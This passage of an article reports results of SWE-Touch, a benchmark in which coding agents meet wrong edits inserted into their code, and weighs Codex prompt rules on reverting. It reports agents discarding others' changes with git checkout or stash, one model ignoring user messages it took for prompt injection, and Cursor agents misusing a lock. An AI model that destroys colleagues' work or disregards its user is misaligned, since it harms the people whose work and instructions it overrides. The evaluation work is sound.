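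Tan and colleagues also tried small edits that took a correct step towards the solution. Across seven models, these lowered the success rate by an average of 0.1 points, while the wrong edits lowered it by 7.2 points. Somebody else's change to the code therefore did little harm in itself. This counts against the first Codex wording, under which an agent stops for helpful and harmful edits alike. It also suggests that noticing a change helps an agent little unless it can judge whether the change is right.

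#### Keeping, replacing and reconciling

The study examined what agents did with the edits in all 526 runs where a model failed with the edits on a task it had solved alone. It did not measure how often agents noticed the edits. The wrong code remained in 63.3% of these runs. In another 13.9%, the agent replaced it with something else that was wrong, and in 11.6% it corrected only part of the affected code. GPT 5.5, one of the nine models tested, assigned these categories in two independent passes, which agreed in 93.9% of cases.

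The two MiniMax models and DeepSeek V4 Pro kept the wrong code in more than 70% of their failures. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 17.2% of its failures, and more often wrote an incorrect replacement.

In a separate sample of 90 runs, about half of them successful, agents removed or worked against the last edit in 64 runs and kept or extended it in 25. Of the 64, 18 still failed, so rejecting the edit was not enough. The agent also had to write a correct repair and check it.

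In two failures, a reasonable precaution went wrong. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 took the user's messages for a prompt injection, an attempt to smuggle instructions into the material an agent reads, and ignored them. It wrote the correct fix but never removed the inserted code, so the final file contained the fix followed by three copies of the wrong edit.

In the other, GPT 5.5 listed the uncommitted changes before it began, so that it could build on them "without accidentally reverting anything". It found the user's edit, deliberately preserved it, and failed the task. Its handling of the edit was close to the instructions in the Codex prompts, although the test did not use Codex.

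### What a fair comparison would need

SWE-Touch cannot show whether Codex's ban on reverting is a good rule. In the main test, the inserted edits were always wrong, so an agent usually gained by discarding them. Claude Opus 4.8 often did this with "git checkout" or "git stash", and lost only 1.8 points overall. In a real repository, the same habit could destroy a colleague's work, which the benchmark does not penalise.

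Asking would not have helped much either, because the simulated user sincerely believed in the edits. The experiments did not compare different instructions, so they don't show whether a line in the prompt about unexpected edits would have reduced the losses.

OpenAI's test scores don't isolate the effect of the wording either, because the models that probably came with the second and third wordings also had different training. The prompt changes show that OpenAI came to prefer fewer interruptions while still protecting other people's work. OpenAI may have had internal evidence for this, but the prompts don't show whether the later rules led to better results or how reliably the models followed them. More detailed instructions did not stop Cursor's agents, for example, from misusing their lock.

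A fair test would use the same model on the same tasks and change only the rule. It would need a realistic mix of helpful, unrelated and conflicting edits, made by people, agents still at work and agents that had crashed. It would also need to measure tasks solved, work lost, questions asked and time spent waiting for answers. Some runs should have two agents with the same rule, since a wording that works for one agent may make two agents both stop or interfere with each other.

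Such a test would have to be large, because serious losses are probably rare. Suppose one wording led to lost work in 5% of runs and another in 3%. Researchers would need about 1,500 runs with each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.
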